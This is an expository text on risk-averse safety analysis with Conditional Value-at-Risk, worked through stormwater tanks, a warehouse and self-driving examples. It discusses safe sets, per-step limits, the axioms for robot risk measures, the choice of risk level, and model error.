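A safety requirement can also concern the state from which a system starts. Before a storm, for example, an operator may need to know how far to drain the tanks. Chapman, Fauß and Smith define a risk-averse safe set for this purpose. It contains every starting state from which some policy can keep the CVaR of the peak violation at or below a limit r. In the two-tank system, if k_1 and k_2 are the highest acceptable levels, the violation at levels x_1 and x_2 can be

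g(x) = max{ x_1 − k_1, x_2 − k_2, 0 }.

Lowering α or r never adds a state to the set and usually removes some.

*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) shows that a safe set defined with CVaR generalises the older probabilistic safe set, which contains the states from which the probability of any violation can be kept below a limit. The two coincide when the cost is 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, and α is 1, because CVaR is then the mean cost, which equals the probability of a violation.

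They also give a way to avoid carrying the highest cost so far. For any γ ≥ 1,

CVaR_α(Y) ≤ (1/γ) log( (1/α) E[ Σ exp(γ g(x_t)) ] ),

where the sum runs over all times t. The sum is never smaller than exp(γY), so this is a looser form of the exponential bound behind EVaR. Ordinary dynamic programming on the original states can minimise the expected sum, and one table serves every α because α enters only at the end.

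Any starting state that passes this test is in the safe set, but the test can reject safe states. If the water never rises above its limits during the storm's 49 time points, the true CVaR is zero, but at α = 10% the bound is 6.2 feet for γ = 1 and 0.62 feet for γ = 10. The designer therefore has to tune γ.

### How often and how badly

Many safety rules limit the probability of harm but not its size. A cap on CVaR also caps VaR, so it limits that probability too. If CVaR_α(Z) ≤ t, the cost Z exceeds t with probability at most α. Otherwise the worst fraction α of cases would consist entirely of costs above t, so their average would exceed t.

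The converse is false. Gamble costs more than 20 in only 5% of storms, which satisfies a rule that allows 10%, but its CVaR at 10% is 25. A probability limit implies a CVaR limit only if the designer also knows the highest possible cost. If the cost never exceeds M and exceeds t with probability at most p, setting s = t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ t + p(M − t)/α.

With t = 20, M = 40 and p = 5%, this guarantees a CVaR of at most 30 for Gamble.

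When harm is a yes-or-no event, CVaR adds no information beyond the probability of harm. If the cost is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and harm has probability p, CVaR is p/α up to a maximum of 1. Limiting CVaR to 1/2, for example, is the same as limiting p to α/2. A designer can therefore set the limit on the probability directly, which is easier to explain.

CVaR can also be too strict if only the probability of exceeding a cost threshold matters. Suppose a policy costs 19 in 91% of storms and 22 in the other 9%. It satisfies a rule that allows costs above 20 in up to 10% of storms, but its CVaR at 10% is 21.7, so it would violate a CVaR limit of 20.

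Severity matters most when some harm is unavoidable. In a large enough storm, every pump setting leads to an overflow. The probability of an overflow is then 1 under every policy, so minimising it does not favour smaller overflows. Similarly, a car that can no longer avoid hitting a barrier may still be able to hit it at 20 rather than 60 kilometres per hour, but the probability of a collision is 1 at either speed. Wang and Chapman say that the car should then minimise the accelerations people experience, to make injuries less severe.

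Approaches other than CVaR also treat risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. *Foundations of Risk Measurement. I. Risk As Probable Loss* proposes several sets of axioms for when one distribution of outcomes is at least as risky as another, based on the joint effects of the probability of a loss and the distribution of losses.

### Limiting risk or minimising it

A designer can either minimise a risk measure, or minimise the average cost while keeping the risk measure below a limit. Wang and Chapman treat both as cases of the general problem of minimising one quantity subject to limits on others. The two approaches can lead to very different policies.

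Suppose a third policy costs 13.9 in every storm. Its CVaR at 10% is 13.9, below Steady's 14, so a designer who minimises CVaR would choose it. Compared with Steady, it lowers the average cost in the worst tenth of storms by 0.1 but raises the overall average by 1.9. A designer who minimises the average subject to a CVaR limit of 14 would choose Steady. A limit therefore suits a requirement that sets an acceptable level of risk, because it stops the designer from raising the average cost to reduce CVaR below that level.

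However, a limit may be impossible to meet. If the limit is 13, none of the three policies complies, so the problem has no solution. Minimising CVaR would still find the best available policy. This matters for a controller that must keep running through a storm worse than the designers expected.

A limit can also make randomisation worthwhile. Gamble alone exceeds a CVaR limit of 20, but a controller that runs Gamble 46% of the time and Steady otherwise just meets it, with a slightly lower average cost than Steady alone. As with a limit on variance, a regulator may need to forbid such mixtures explicitly.

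### Limiting the risk of every step

Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, minimise the average total cost subject to a CVaR limit at every step. Let d be the distance between the next state and a safe region. In every state that the system reaches, the controller may choose only actions for which the CVaR of d is at most δ. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, an action is acceptable if some s satisfies

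s + E[max{d − s, 0}]/α ≤ δ.

The computer chooses s together with the action, so dynamic programming works on the original states. Recomputing the plan at a later state also gives no reason to change it, because the limit always applies to the risk measured from the current state.

The test case is a warehouse that should hold between 0 and 100 items. The operator can order up to 32 items at each stage, and demand averages 20. At α = 10%, tightening the limit δ raised the average cost and reduced the number of starting stocks from which any policy could comply. This number falls partly because the controller must avoid any state from which it couldn't meet a later limit. It must do so even at the highest possible demand, so a limit on the worst tenth of outcomes can end up restricting all of them.

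The guarantee is weak over the whole run. Samuelson and Yang prove that the system stays within δ of the safe region at all T steps with probability at least (1 − α)^T. At α = 5% and 48 steps, this bound is only 8.5%. Guaranteeing 95% for the whole storm would require an α of about 0.1% at each step, and samples provide little information about the tail at that level.

Two examples show what can go wrong. In both, violations in different intervals are independent, and the CVaR at the 5% level in each interval equals the limit of 1.

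| Violation in each interval | CVaR at 5%, one interval | Chance of a violation during the storm | CVaR at 5% of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 2, probability 2.5% | 1 | 70% | 2 |
| Size 50, probability 0.1% | 1 | 4.7% | 46.9 |

In the first example, few storms pass without a violation. In the second, violations are rare, but the CVaR of the peak is nearly 47 times the limit for one interval. It could not be much higher. The peak never exceeds the total, and Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues point out that, by subadditivity, the CVaR of a total is at most the sum of the CVaRs of its steps. Here that sum is 48 times the limit.

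Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues argue for assessing the whole run as a unit in some applications. A limit on each step works better when different people are exposed at different times, because it gives each of them the same protection. It is poorly suited to a rule about storms, and dividing a storm into shorter intervals further weakens the guarantee for the whole storm.

### Axioms for robots

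Majumdar and Pavone argue that designers should first agree on the properties a risk measure must have. They think regulators may one day require officially approved measures, and they warn that a robot whose measure lacks these properties can behave unreasonably and unsafely. They start from the four coherence axioms and add two more.

- Law invariance: two costs with the same distribution have the same risk.
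- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum is the sum of their risks.

Only the distortion risk measures satisfy all six axioms. A theorem from finance shows that these are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, including the mean and the worst case. The table shows which axioms the other criteria fail.

| Measure | Axioms that it fails |
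|---|---|
| CVaR, mean, worst case | None |
| VaR | Subadditivity |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | Comonotone additivity |
| Exponential utility | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean plus variance | Monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |

Mean plus variance satisfies translation equivariance, because adding a fixed amount to every cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged. Majumdar and Pavone also list it as failing this property, which is a mistake.

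Monotonicity is as persuasive for physical harm as for money, since a policy that injures more people in every possible outcome is clearly worse. Comonotone additivity also carries over fairly well. Suppose that one outlet spills 0, 0 or 3 in a light, medium or heavy storm, and another spills 0, 3 or 3, with each type of storm equally likely. With κ = 1, the mean plus upper semideviation is 4 for the combined spill, but assessing the outlets separately and adding the results gives 4.33. The lower combined figure implies a benefit from diversification, though there is none because the outlets never compensate for each other.

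The case for translation equivariance and subadditivity depends more on the losses being monetary. A known charge adds to the deposit that Majumdar and Pavone imagine, but physical harm often has thresholds. If a river can absorb 10 units of a pollutant, a spill of 5 that is sure to happen leaves room for only 5 more, and it may be right to avoid a gamble that was acceptable before. Translation equivariance rules out this change in preference.

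Subadditivity is appropriate only if good luck in one place makes up for bad luck in another. That is true for a utility's repair budget, but not for the residents below one outlet, who gain nothing if another outlet stays dry. If each neighbourhood has its own claim to protection, the regulator should set separate limits instead of one limit on the total.

Law invariance is reasonable only if the cost reflects the circumstances of the harm. A spill of 10 may do more damage in a dry month, when the river is low, than in a wet one. Two controllers can have the same distribution of spills even if only one of them spills mostly in dry months. A law-invariant risk measure assigns both the same risk unless the designer counts a dry-month spill as a larger cost.

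Majumdar and Pavone require all harm to be priced in advance. This would answer these objections, but it moves the hardest judgements about harm into the cost function, where the axioms don't apply.

For sequential problems, Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting a distortion measure to make plans time consistent, but the nested measure is generally not law invariant for the total. In the earlier storm example, the certification agency would have to demand twice the deposit because of a forecast that changes neither the decision nor the distribution of the total. Majumdar and Pavone admit that nested measures are harder to interpret and ask whether the conflict between time consistency and law invariance can be avoided. It largely cannot, because under the conditions of Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, only the mean and the worst case are coherent, law invariant and time consistent.

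### Choosing the level

CVaR satisfies the axioms at every level α, so the designer still has to choose α. A level that sounds cautious may provide no protection against the harm that matters most.

Suppose a self-driving car's policy leads to a delay with a cost of 5 in 1% of trips and a fatal crash with a cost of 10,000 in one trip in a million. Its CVaR at 1% is about 6, of which delays contribute about 5. A second policy halves the cost of each delay but doubles the number of fatal crashes. Its CVaR at 1% is about 4.5, so a designer who minimises this CVaR would choose it. Minimising the average cost leads to the same choice, because practically every costly trip is already in the worst 1%. At 0.001%, however, the first policy has the lower CVaR, about 1,005 compared with 2,002.

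The level used for conditional value-at-risk should therefore be close to the frequency of the harm that the requirement addresses, and the unit of exposure should be stated. In a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day, the worst 1% of trips is 100 trips a day.

Defenders of CVaR reply that α at least has a plain meaning, so people can notice and dispute a bad choice. Because one table covers every α, designers can also postpone the choice until they have shown stakeholders how the policy changes with α and how much each degree of caution worsens the average outcome.

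Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a program could learn the measure by observing how people evaluate risk in an application and finding a distortion measure that explains their choices. This could reveal how cautious experienced drivers or operators are. But the learned measure would reproduce the attitudes of the people who make the decisions, who may not be the people who would be harmed.

### Costs outside and inside the tail

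CVaR may not change when costs outside the worst fraction α change. Within that fraction, every unit of cost has equal weight. For example, a policy that always costs 25 has the same CVaR at 10% as Gamble, although Gamble's cost can reach 40.

Weighted averages of CVaRs address both problems. Giving some weight to the mean makes every extra unit of cost count, and giving some weight to CVaR at a lower level makes the rarest costs count more. With half the weight on CVaR at 10% and half on CVaR at 5%, Gamble scores 32.5 and the constant policy still scores 25. The weighted average satisfies all six axioms, but the designer has more weights to choose and can no longer state the criterion in one sentence. Chapman, Fauß and Smith consider plain CVaR more intuitive than these mixtures for that reason.

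### When the modelled tail is wrong

Every criterion here depends on probabilities from a model, which are usually least certain in the tail. In the stormwater study, Chapman, Fauß and Smith take the runoff probabilities from a simulated design storm, a synthetic rainfall series that is based on historical data and that local governments use for regulations. If heavy rain is more common now than in those data, the calculated CVaR is too low.

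The best argument for CVaR here comes from its dual form. By that form, Gamble's CVaR of 25 at the 10% level is also an upper bound on its true average cost, as long as no outcome's true probability is more than ten times the model's estimate.

This protection covers the true average and not the true CVaR. If the bad storm really has a probability of 10%, Gamble's CVaR at 10% is 40. A designer who wants protection from both bad luck and model error has to be cautious about both. If the model understates probabilities by a factor of at most k, then

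true CVaR at level α ≤ modelled CVaR at level α/k.

This follows from the dual form, because model error multiplies a probability by at most k and the adversary multiplies it by at most a further 1/α. In the example, k = 2 and the modelled CVaR at 5% is indeed 40. However, the designer needs evidence for k, and lowering the level makes the estimate depend on even fewer samples.

Some errors are outside this guarantee at every level. Multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero, so if the model leaves out a blocked outlet, no α makes the controller prepare for one. The dual form also changes only the probabilities, not the costs. If the bad storm costs 60 instead of 40, even the worst case in the model is too low. Designers can add rare failures and larger costs to the model, but only those they anticipate.

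### Harm that the cost function leaves out

A risk measure accounts only for harm that the cost function includes. In Chapman, Fauß and Smith's stormwater system, water that leaves through the storm sewer reaches a nearby water body without penalty. Wang and Chapman mention that a stormwater system may also need to hold water long enough to improve its quality. Minimising the CVaR of peak water levels does not reward this. The controller may even release water sooner to make room in the tanks, and a lower α could make it do so more readily.

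The missing harm can be added to the cost, but this requires an exchange rate, such as how large a decline in water quality is as bad as a foot of flooding. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting the cost function to produce cautious behaviour can become "cost function hacking" and can make a robot behave irrationally. Their warning concerns designers who use the cost function to express an attitude to risk, so it does not apply to adding a real harm.

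Separate limits avoid some of these exchange rates. In Wang and Chapman's general problem, a designer can, for example, minimise energy use while limiting the CVaR of the peak water level and the probability of releasing water too early. Each limit can use the measure and the level that suit the harm it covers. Designers still have to identify every harm that needs a limit, and people who live near the system may know of harms that the designers have missed.
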